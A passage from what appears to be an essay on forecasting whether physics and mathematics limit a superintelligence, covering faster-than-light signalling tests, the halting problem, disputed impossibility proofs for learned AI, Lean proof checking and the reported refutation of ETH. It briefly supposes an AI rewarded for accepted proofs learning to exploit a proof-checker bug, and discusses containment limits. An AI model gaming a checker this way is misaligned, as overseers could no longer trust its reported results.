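The theorem depends on the usual rule for calculating probabilities in quantum mechanics and assumes that Alice's equipment acts only on her own particle. The second assumption already rules out a direct faster-than-light influence from her laboratory to the other particle's, so the theorem proves only that entanglement doesn't add one.

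A further premise is that quantum mechanics is linear. If a device turns state A into A′ and state B into B′, it must turn a combination of A and B into the same combination of A′ and B′. Suppose Bob had a device that left vertical and horizontal photons alone but turned both kinds of diagonal photon vertical. This would break linearity, because a diagonal photon is a combination of vertical and horizontal. Bob's filter would then pass half the photons if Alice had tested for vertical and horizontal, and all of them if she had tested along the diagonals. Alice could therefore send Bob any message, using a few dozen pairs per bit.

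In the early 1980s Nick Herbert proposed a faster-than-light telegraph that would work by making many copies of one photon from an entangled pair. Checking his scheme helped lead William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, to prove in 1982 that the linearity of quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a slightly nonlinear version of quantum mechanics to give experimenters an alternative to test. Nicolas Gisin soon pointed out that it would allow faster-than-light signals. Joseph Polchinski found that altering the theory to prevent this would instead allow communication between different branches of the quantum state. Experiments with trapped ions have found no trace of nonlinearity, but they tested small systems.

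### The tightest tests

Lorentz invariance supports both the light-speed limit and Carroll's argument, and the credence it deserves depends heavily on direct tests. Three recent tests used particles, light and gravitational waves that had travelled enormous distances.

#### A neutrino in the Mediterranean

In February 2023 KM3NeT, a detector that physicists are building on the floor of the Mediterranean, recorded a particle track that indicated the most energetic neutrino yet seen, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ electronvolts. *KM3NeT Constraint on Lorentz-Violating Superluminal Neutrino Velocity* (Adriani, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses the neutrino's arrival to limit how much faster than light neutrinos could travel. A neutrino moving faster than light would keep losing energy by creating electrons and their antiparticles, at a rate proportional to E⁵δ³, where E is the neutrino's energy and δ is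 the square of its speed (in units of the speed of light) minus one. With too large a δ, a neutrino this energetic would have lost its energy before reaching the detector.

If the neutrino came from outside the Milky Way, as its direction makes likely, δ is less than 4.2 × 10⁻²². The excess speed is half of δ, so it is less than about two parts in 10²². If the neutrino travelled only the radius of the Milky Way, the limit on δ rises to 1.8 × 10⁻²¹. Distance makes little difference because the limit depends on its cube root. Energy matters more. It could be as low as half the central figure or more than three times as high, but even the lowest value changes the limit by less than a factor of ten.

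The team used a distance of 3.3 million light years for a source outside the galaxy. Over that distance, a neutrino at the limit would arrive about 22 nanoseconds before light. In OPERA's mistaken result, neutrinos gained nearly three times as much over 730 kilometres.

Nobody could time this neutrino because its source is unknown. The limit therefore depends on the theory of how a faster-than-light neutrino would lose energy, and it assumes that electrons don't also exceed the speed of light. A more detailed calculation in *Superluminal constraints from ultra-high-energy neutrino events* (2025) gives limits about 20% tighter for a nearby source. *Constraints on Lorentz-invariance violation in the neutrino sector from the ultrahigh-energy event* (2025) reports that existing neutrino data give no high-confidence limit if the violation grows in direct proportion to energy.

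#### The brightest gamma-ray burst

Light can be used to test that other possibility, because some attempts to combine quantum theory with gravity predict that the speed of light depends slightly on its energy. On 9 October 2022, LHAASO, a mountain observatory in Sichuan, recorded the early light from the brightest gamma-ray burst on record. Within about an hour, it detected more than 64,000 high-energy photons that had travelled for roughly two billion years.

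In *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (2024), Cao, Aharonian and colleagues sorted the gamma-ray burst's photons into ten groups by approximate energy and checked whether the higher-energy groups brightened and faded earlier or later than the others. They found no significant difference. To check for bias in the method, they shuffled the photons' energies and arrival times 1,000 times and corrected for the small effect that appeared in the shuffled data.

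Physicists express limits on how the speed of light varies with energy as the energy at which the change would become large. If the change is proportional to energy and makes light faster, that energy must be above 1.1 × 10²⁰ gigaelectronvolts. This is about nine times the Planck energy, where physicists expect gravity and quantum theory to become equally important. A photon of 10¹² electronvolts could then exceed the ordinary speed of light by at most nine parts in 10¹⁸. If the change grows with the square of the energy, the limit is 7.0 × 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts. This is far below the Planck energy, so the limit does not rule out a squared effect that becomes large at the Planck energy.

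#### Two neutron stars

The third test compared the speeds of light and gravity. On 17 August 2017 detectors in the United States and Italy picked up gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars about 130 million light years away, and a satellite saw gamma rays from the same part of the sky 1.74 seconds later. *Gravitational Waves and Gamma-Rays from a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017) puts the probability that the two signals coincided by chance at five in 100 million.

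If the gravitational waves and gamma rays left together, the gravitational waves arrived 1.74 seconds earlier. Even at the shortest distance consistent with the data, they would then have travelled faster than light by at most seven parts in 10¹⁶. If the gamma rays left a few seconds later, as many models predict, the gravitational waves could instead have been slower than light by up to three parts in 10¹⁵. More exotic assumptions about when the gamma rays left widen the range about a hundredfold.

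| What travelled | Most it could have beaten light by | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves from merging neutron stars | 7 parts in 10¹⁶ | The gamma rays did not leave first |
| Gamma rays of 10¹² electronvolts | 9 parts in 10¹⁸ | The effect is proportional to energy |
| KM3NeT's neutrino | 2 parts in 10²² | It came from outside the Milky Way, and electrons do not exceed the speed of light |

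Each limit applies only to the conditions of the test. *Probing the speed of gravity with LVK, LISA, and joint observations* (2022) points out that the 2017 result covers gravitational waves of 10 to 1,000 cycles per second and assumes they all travel at the same speed. In some alternative theories of gravity, lower-frequency waves could travel at a different speed, as long as the speed approaches that of light within that range. The three tests also involve only known carriers, so they can't exclude an undiscovered one that travels faster than light.

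*Perspectives and Questions* (2025), an agenda for particle physics, lists among its open questions whether Lorentz invariance is exact and what it would mean for causality to be violated. These questions give forecasters little reason to doubt the practical limit. Even if Lorentz invariance failed by as much as these tests still allow, a message sent with such neutrinos would beat light by only a few nanoseconds on a journey longer than the history of our species. A forecasting question about faster-than-light signalling should therefore specify how much faster than light the signal must travel. Otherwise, a tiny correction to relativity could settle the question without making a useful signal possible.

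### Warp drives, wormholes and a hidden frame

Under general relativity, nothing can overtake a ray of light passing beside it. The theory doesn't limit the shape of space in the same way, so a traveller might arrive before light that took the ordinary route. The light-speed limit might also fail if Lorentz invariance is only approximate.

#### Warp drives

In 1994 Miguel Alcubierre found a solution of Einstein's equations in which space shrinks in front of a ship and expands behind it. The bubble around the ship can move at any speed, although the ship never outruns light within the bubble. The solution requires regions of negative energy, meaning less energy than empty space.

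Negative energy exists in tiny amounts. Quantum theory predicts some between two metal plates placed very close together, and experimenters have measured the resulting force. But the theory also seems to imply that the more negative the energy is, the less time it can last. In 1997 Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford applied this restriction to a bubble big enough for a ship and found that it needed billions of times more energy than the visible universe contains. Two years later Chris Van Den Broeck reduced this to a few times the mass of the Sun with a bubble that is tiny on the outside but large on the inside. Other physicists have described bubbles that need no negative energy, including one published in 2024 that stays below the speed of light.

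The crew also couldn't steer or stop the bubble once it was moving faster than light, because nothing they did could reach its front wall. Someone would have to prepare the route beforehand, travelling no faster than light, so the first message along any new route would arrive no sooner than a light signal.

#### Wormholes

A wormhole is a tunnel between two distant places. Michael Morris and Kip Thorne showed in 1988 that keeping one open long enough for someone to pass through would also require negative energy. With Ulvi Yurtsever, they showed that taking one end of a wormhole on a fast trip and bringing it back would turn the wormhole into a time machine, for much the same reason that the spaceship's reply reached the Earth too early. Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that the laws of physics always prevent time machines, but nobody has proved it.

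In 2018 Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov described a wormhole that would be held open by a kind of negative energy that quantum theory allows. Going through it takes longer than going round the outside, so it could not carry a signal faster than light. To build a useful wormhole, an agent would need much more negative energy than anyone knows how to produce, and a way to create two connected openings. The agent would then have to carry one opening to its destination at less than the speed of light.

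#### A hidden frame

The loop with the spaceship works only if the ship can send signals as fast, relative to itself, as the Earth can relative to itself. If nature has one special state of motion, and faster-than-light signals always move forward in time for an observer in that state, no reply can arrive before its message was sent. Faster-than-light signals would then be consistent with causality, but Lorentz invariance would be false.

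This would require an undiscovered carrier that depends on the special frame and also interacts with ordinary matter, so that it could be sent and received. These two properties conflict because, in quantum field theory, a particle that breaks Lorentz invariance usually passes some of the violation on to every particle it interacts with. Tests as precise as the ones above should already have detected a carrier that interacted strongly enough to be practical, unless something cancelled its effects.

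In the interpretation of quantum mechanics that Louis de Broglie and David Bohm developed, particles have definite positions, and a hidden influence passes instantly between entangled particles. Nobody can use this influence to send a message, because the positions are random in exactly the way that cancels its effect. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that matter left over from the early universe might not be random in this way, and that anyone who found some could use it to signal faster than light. Nobody has found any, and most physicists do not accept the de Broglie-Bohm interpretation.

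### An illustrative set of probabilities

Suppose the claim is that no agent can deliver a message over a kilometre or more at least 1% sooner than light would arrive by the ordinary route through empty space. Each doubt about this claim falls under one of the four links from the microscope example. New physics, such as a hidden frame or nonlinear quantum mechanics, is a reason to doubt the law. Warp drives and wormholes are reasons to doubt the premises, since the usual argument assumes that space has no shortcuts. The fourth link cannot fail, because the claim covers every method of delivery.

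A broken link doesn't by itself make faster-than-light signalling possible, so each link also needs a probability that a usable signal exists if that link breaks. For the second question, a superintelligence has a century to find and build the device. All the input probabilities in the table are invented.

| Link | Chance it fails | Usable signal possible if it fails | Contribution to "possible at all" | Built within a century if possible | Contribution to "achieved" |
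|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 in a million | 1 in 20 | 5 in a million |
| Derivation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in 20 | 0.05 in a million |
| Premises | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 1,000 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Substitute route | 0, by wording | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | | | about 1,100 in a million | | about 6 in a million |

The probability that faster-than-light signalling is possible at all is about 0.11%, or one in 900. The probability that a superintelligence achieves it within a century is about one in 165,000.

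The first row gives the law a one in 1,000 chance of failing somewhere an agent could reach. This is much higher than its chance of failing in an ordinary laboratory, because the row also covers large quantum machines and other conditions that nobody has tested. Most conceivable failures would be too small to use or would make particles slower than light, so the next figure is only one in ten. The derivation gets a much smaller chance of failure than a single careful paper would, because so many students and physicists have repeated it. The figure for the premises is one in 50 because nobody has proved that shortcuts through space are impossible. Even if they are possible, they may all resemble the 2018 wormhole and take longer than the ordinary route.

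In this example, the probability that all four links hold is only about 98%, but the credence in the limit itself is 99.89% because a broken link usually leaves other obstacles in place. In the microscope example, the doubts lowered the credence because a broken last link meant that the goal was possible.

The input that matters most depends on the question. Raising the chance that space allows shortcuts tenfold, to 20%, raises the probability that faster-than-light signalling is possible at all from 0.11% to about 1%, but raises the probability that it is achieved within a century only from 6 to 15 in a million. Raising the chance that the law fails tenfold, to 1%, almost doubles the first probability and raises the second to about 51 in a million. The difference comes from construction time, since building a wormhole may take the mass of a star, whereas an undiscovered quantum effect might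 need only a laboratory. Tests of quantum mechanics in large systems therefore matter more to a forecast of the next century than new warp-drive designs do.

A third question is whether the limit will stop a superintelligence from doing what it wants, and the probability of that can be much lower. A message takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to get from Earth to Mars, but an AI that needed quick decisions there could run a copy of itself on Mars. Genewein and colleagues list the ability to copy an AI together with its memories among the advantages of digital systems over biological ones. Two copies with the same plans and the same model of events could often act in step without waiting for each other's messages, though they would still be slow to react to surprises at the other end. The fourth link cannot fail if the goal is the faster-than-light signal itself, but it could easily have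 a probability below one half if the goal is coordination between planets.

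## Mathematical theorems and whether they reach the capability in question

Physicists may find conditions under which relativity fails, but no discovery in physics can overturn a correct mathematical proof. A short proof that thousands of people have checked therefore deserves even more confidence than the light-speed limit. The main doubt about a mathematical limit is whether the theorem applies to the task an AI system faces.

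### The halting problem

Turing's theorem that no program can always tell whether a program will stop has a proof of four steps.

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that can do this. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
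3. Give D its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

This argument doesn't depend on how clever H is, so it applies to any superintelligence whose behavior an ordinary computer could reproduce with enough time and memory.

The theorem does not settle whether a particular program stops. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which Turing machines with five internal states ever stop when started on a blank tape. Turing machines are simple imaginary computers, and about 17 trillion of them have five states. The slowest one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. The group has also found six-state machines whose behaviour depends on unsolved problems about numbers.

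Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easier to check. A program always stops if every loop in it has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. Even without such rules, a computer with finite memory and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a large enough machine could determine which. This is little help in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible states. The difference between solving a problem in principle and solving it efficiently therefore matters to a forecaster, and Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that it matters to philosophy as well as to engineering.

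The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that is usually right. In 2006 Joel Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that, for one standard type of Turing machine, a single method can decide for almost all programs whether they halt. The method works because most random machines of that type soon run off the end of their tape. The programs people care about are not random, so a high success rate on most programs is a poor guide to how well a checker would do on them.

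In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Turing's result to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because no procedure can decide for every program whether running it would harm people. But an engineer needs a guarantee for only one system and can design it to be easier to check. Doing this for a superintelligence may still be extremely hard, but that claim needs separate evidence.

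### Gödel and no free lunch

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from them. A slightly weaker version follows from Turing's theorem that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose the axioms proved only true statements and settled every statement of the form "program P stops on input x". A computer could then search all possible proofs until it found one that P stops or one that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, so axioms that prove only true statements must leave some statements of this form unsettled.

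One such statement concerns a Turing machine with 745 states that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. A mathematician or an AI could settle the question by adding a new axiom.

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's theorem that human thought must involve something no ordinary computer can do, since mathematicians can see that certain unprovable statements are true. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) classes this as a claim that human-level language is uncomputable. The usual objection is that mathematicians can see this only if they know their own reasoning is consistent, and they don't know that. The theorem also has little effect on most mathematical work. *AI Mathematician* (He, 2026) quotes the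 mathematician Minhyong Kim as saying that "the practicing mathematician hardly ever worries about Gödel". When forecasting whether AI will prove a given conjecture, the risk that a proof is hard to find should usually count for much more than the risk that none exists.

Under the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs. For example, suppose a program has to predict yes or no for three cases it has never seen, and all eight patterns of answers are equally likely. Whatever it predicts, it will be right about half the time on average.

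The world has patterns that almost all of those rules lack. For example, neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a type of neural network that uses this learns to recognise images much faster than one that does not. The theorems show that every learner needs built-in assumptions, but they don't limit how well a learner with suitable assumptions can do.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

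A more recent theorem seems to apply to AI directly. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level cognition by training a system on data. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under generous conditions. She can collect error-free samples of how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, short enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

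Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. She does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is subject to the same limit on how fast it can shrink.

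Under the Ingenia Theorem, no method can do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The theorem depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.

Van Rooij and colleagues' proof starts from a different problem, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. The input is random strings of bits, each labeled yes or no. The task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, given a promise that one of the two is true.

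1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method.
2. Give it Hirahara's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which contradicts his result, so no fast learning method exists.

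Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, while Hirahara's strings can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those strings, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed rules are too hard to learn from examples.

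He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels on ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that computers cannot feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although they have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because the general problem is hard. Computers can quickly solve such a puzzle if each condition names only two variables instead of three.

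Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty, because actual engineers have worse data and need much better performance than the result assumes. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions make the task easier, but that requiring the method to work for any source of data makes it harder. The result is therefore not a lower limit for human data.

#### Could the proof be repaired?

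A repair would have to show that human behaviour is hard to learn, which requires a mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has. Guerzhoy considers looking instead for some part of human behaviour that is hard enough. For example, people can follow encryption algorithms, and the output of a good one looks random to anyone without the key. But people normally do this with pen and paper or a computer. If the training data include the intermediate steps or the program, learning may be easy. If the data leave out a secret key, neither a learner nor another person could predict the result.

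Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct answer to Guerzhoy. Their nearest defence is that they did not allow completely arbitrary data, since a computer must be able to sample it quickly. Guerzhoy points out that this still allows strings of nonsense that no person would write. A 2024 report of a talk by van Rooij, published on the Dutch language-research website Neerlandistiek, states the theorem more carefully, saying that the learning problem is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But AI developers do make such assumptions when they choose a type of network, and Guerzhoy also objects to the missing assumptions about the data.

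Neither side had changed its position by 2026. Guerzhoy's reply came out that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest still called AI systems decoys in their 2026 paper *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, and cited their theorem as the reason.

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, and the theorem's low standard of success is another reason to doubt that the theorem applies. The program only has to do noticeably better than random guessing, and a chatbot that answers a question in relevant, grammatical English already does far better than a program that picks letters at random. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing systems fail even this standard, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They could correctly reply that success in situations of one size does not prove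 success in larger ones, but for the same reason their theorem does not rule out success at any particular size.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds that evolution produced human language by a physical process. If no feasible process could do this, either the conjecture behind the theorem is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good argument against the claim that human-level minds are infeasible to produce at all. It is weaker against the narrower claim that nobody can produce one from samples of behaviour, because evolution did not learn from such samples.

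A forecaster might, for example, give 97% to the underlying conjecture, 99% to the proof, and 3% to the premise that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases. The chance that the theorem blocks human-like AI is then about 3%. The other 97% is not the probability that such AI can be learned, which depends on other evidence. Guerzhoy says he has not proved that it can be learned either.

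In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach the same conclusion as van Rooij without her theorem. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture. They discount rising test scores, which they attribute partly to flawed tests and to training data that contained the answers. If they are right about the tests, there is less evidence that AI is improving, but that does not make artificial general intelligence impossible. Their main premise is also about modelling human behaviour, and a system could outperform research institutes without reproducing it.

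### Incompleteness and chaos combined

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) tries to derive a limit on AI from two established results, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the rapid growth of small errors in chaotic systems. Ganguly claims that no AI with consistent, computable reasoning can work out, for every chaotic environment it might meet, how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate.

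The paper only sketches a proof. It relates the question to the halting problem but does not show how solving one would solve the other, the step needed for a proof. It also asserts, without constructing an example, that some AI must be unable to prove some true statement about its own accuracy. The proposition may well be true in some form, because a chaotic environment could contain a computer, and predicting that computer forever could require solving the halting problem.

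Even a complete proof would have little effect on a concrete forecast. A weather service can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed to find out how many days ahead they are usually useful. It doesn't need a method that works for every chaotic system. Ganguly's formula for the prediction limit gives a number once someone has measured how fast errors grow. A superintelligence could make similar estimates for the systems it cares about and revise them when conditions change. Like human forecasters, it would have no guarantee covering every environment.

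Ganguly suggests that the same limits may help explain why language models make more mistakes in long chains of reasoning, but calls this interpretation "illustrative rather than empirical". This interpretation should not change a forecast of the length of tasks that AI will be able to complete.

### How often accepted proofs are wrong

Mathematicians sometimes accept a faulty proof for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

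A published theorem can also be false. Around 1990 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a result about abstract spaces. Carlos Simpson contradicted it in 1998, but Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in the meantime, was not sure it was wrong until 2013.

In 1935 the Belgian mathematician Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of about 500 errors by more than 300 mathematicians, many of them famous. The catalogue cannot give an error rate because it leaves out the correct proofs. To measure the rate, experts would have to recheck a random sample of published proofs line by line.

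A forecaster has to use judgement to estimate the chance that a theorem is false. For example, a long new proof that only a few reviewers have read might have a one in 50 chance of a serious flaw. Many flawed proofs have true conclusions, as Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem did. If one in five flawed proofs has a false conclusion, the chance that the new theorem is false is one in 250. For the halting theorem, the figure should be far below one in a million, because its proof fits on half a page and several computer programs have checked it.

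AI systems now produce so many proofs that checking them by hand is becoming impractical. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch. Many include proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

### What checking in Lean establishes

According to the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux, developers combine language models with proof checkers because a model trained on proofs produces plausible sequences of symbols with no guarantee that they are valid. The checker filters out the invalid ones. Developers can also reward the model for each proof that passes, so it learns to produce more valid proofs.

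Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a fairly small core program, can derive every step from the axioms by fixed rules. This removes almost all the risk of a gap like Kempe's. In 2024, mathematicians translating part of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean found a faulty argument in a 1965 paper that later work had relied on. Specialists soon supplied another proof of the result the project needed.

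The largest remaining risk is that the statement in Lean does not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. It also evaluates 1 divided by 0 as 0. An author who forgets these conventions can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Someone also has to check the proof for extra axioms and unproved steps. Lean can list these, but a person has to read the definitions to check that they match the intended concepts.

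Checking the Ingenia Theorem in Lean could confirm that no fast method learns from every source of data, but the dispute over the theorem would continue because the check would not show whether human behaviour resembles the sources that are hard to learn from.

The kernel can also contain a bug that lets it accept an invalid proof. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof checker of the same kind. Few proofs are likely to depend on such a bug by accident, but an AI rewarded for every accepted proof might learn to exploit one. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel makes this much less likely. A second kernel doesn't help with a misleading definition, since both kernels would receive the same one.

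### Four questions to ask about a theorem

A forecaster can check whether a theorem limits a capability by comparing the problem the theorem covers with what the capability requires. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect chess play on an n-by-n board takes time exponential in n. Their result does not depend on any unproved conjecture, yet chess programs easily beat the best human players, because that only requires playing better than they do on an 8-by-8 board.

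- **Does the theorem concern the worst case or the typical case?** Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result concerns the hardest positions. A program can win without handling these if they seldom arise, but the worst case matters when an opponent can choose it. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* describes AI systems that learned the children's game Nim by playing against themselves. They became competitive but missed the best move in many positions, although Nim has a complete mathematical solution.
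- **Does it require an exact answer or an approximate one?** The theorem is about perfect play. A chess program needs only to play better than its opponent, just as a delivery company can make do with a route slightly longer than the shortest.
- **Does it cover all inputs or only those that occur?** The proof uses specially constructed positions that would hardly ever come up in a game. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia Theorem is of this kind, because human behaviour may never look like the data that make learning hard.
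- **At what input size does the limit matter?** The theorem describes how the work grows as the board gets larger, and real chess always has 64 squares. To turn such a result into a forecast, someone has to estimate the number of steps at the size that matters and compare it with the computing power an AI could have.

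## Unproved conjectures: the Exponential Time Hypothesis and P versus NP

Proofs as strong as the one for n-by-n chess are rare. For most hard computing problems, nobody has proved that no fast method exists, so claims about how long solving them must take rest on conjectures. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of the most widely used of these conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is false. A leading expert had published a probability for ETH years earlier, which forecasters can now compare with what happened.

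### P, NP and 3-SAT

P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as whether any road connects two towns on a map. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. A large sudoku may be hard to fill in, for example, but a finished grid is quick to check. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem in polynomial time doesn't need the evidence.

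Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same set. If P = NP, then a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (28 November 2026) still described it as unsolved.

The logic problem 3-SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy every condition on a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". It is in NP because a computer can check a proposed answer quickly by going down the list. Finding an answer seems much harder, since 100 variables already allow about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means a computer can translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore prove P = NP.

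ETH is the more precise claim that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for the same problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. The best algorithm known before October 2026 took about 2^(0.386n) steps. If ETH is true, researchers might lower 0.386 but could not bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a stronger conjecture about versions of the problem in which each condition can name more than three variables. Under SETH, the best possible exponent approaches *n* as the conditions get longer, so no algorithm is much faster than trying every combination. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies that P and NP differ. A coherent forecaster therefore can't assign ETH a higher probability than P ≠ NP, or SETH a higher probability than ETH.

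### Credences on record

The computer scientist William Gasarch polled his colleagues about P versus NP in 2002, 2012 and 2019.

| Year | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61% | 9% | 87% |
| 2012 | 83% | 9% | 90% |
| 2019 | 88% | 12% | 88% |

Support for P ≠ NP seems to have grown a lot, mostly because fewer respondents gave no opinion or some other answer. Among those who chose a side, the share choosing P ≠ NP hardly changed. Gasarch reported that 99% of the respondents he counted as experts in 2019 chose P ≠ NP.

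That 99% is the share of respondents who think P ≠ NP, not a measure of how confident they are. Someone who is 60% sure gives the same answer in a poll as someone who is 99.9% sure. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, published a table of his own probabilities in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019). He gave 80% to P ≠ NP, 70% to ETH and 25% to SETH. He would have counted towards the 99% even though he thought there was a 20% chance that P = NP.

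Scott Aaronson's 2014 essay *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* argues for much greater confidence. One reason he gives is that researchers in many fields have failed to find fast solutions to thousands of different NP-complete problems. A fast solution to any one of them would give fast solutions to all of them, so each failure counts against P = NP.

He also points to what he calls an invisible fence between problems with fast algorithms and problems that are NP-complete or harder. Researchers keep finding new examples of both, often versions of the same problem, and the two groups come very close without overlapping. For example, if each condition in a 3-SAT formula names three different variables, a fast algorithm can always satisfy at least seven-eighths of the conditions. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is as hard as solving 3-SAT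 itself, even for formulas whose conditions can all be satisfied. If P = NP, there would be no real boundary at seven-eighths, and it would be strange for so many algorithms to stop exactly where the hardness proofs begin.

### The announcements of 26 October 2026

OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on Monday 26 October. Anthropic followed within hours, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, and both companies dated their proofs to 16 October. Each company credited an AI model with the discovery.

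Both algorithms count all the combinations that satisfy a formula, which also reveals whether there are any. Apart from a polynomial factor, they take

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O(…) hides a constant multiplier. The exponent is *n* multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. This contradicts ETH.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with the help of Anthropic's models, describes how Anthropic's version of the algorithm works.

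1. Turn the formula into a network of K nodes. Every two nodes share a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for every combination of its strings. Multiplying one entry from each table and adding up the products for all possible strings gives the number of solutions.
2. Two nodes that share a string must agree on it. Rewrite these tests of agreement as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is cheap to compute.
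3. Merge groups of nodes, which leaves a smaller network of the same kind, and repeat the process on that.

Each extra level of repetition squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 1/√2. After *t* levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2^t and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of √(2^t), so the exponent is proportional to 1/√log K. This produces the square root in the running time. The log log *n* comes from an earlier step that thins out formulas with very many conditions.

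The improvement appears only for enormous inputs. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, the fraction is still 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. It would drop below the old 0.386 only at around 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The real constants are much larger than 1.

### How far people have checked the proofs

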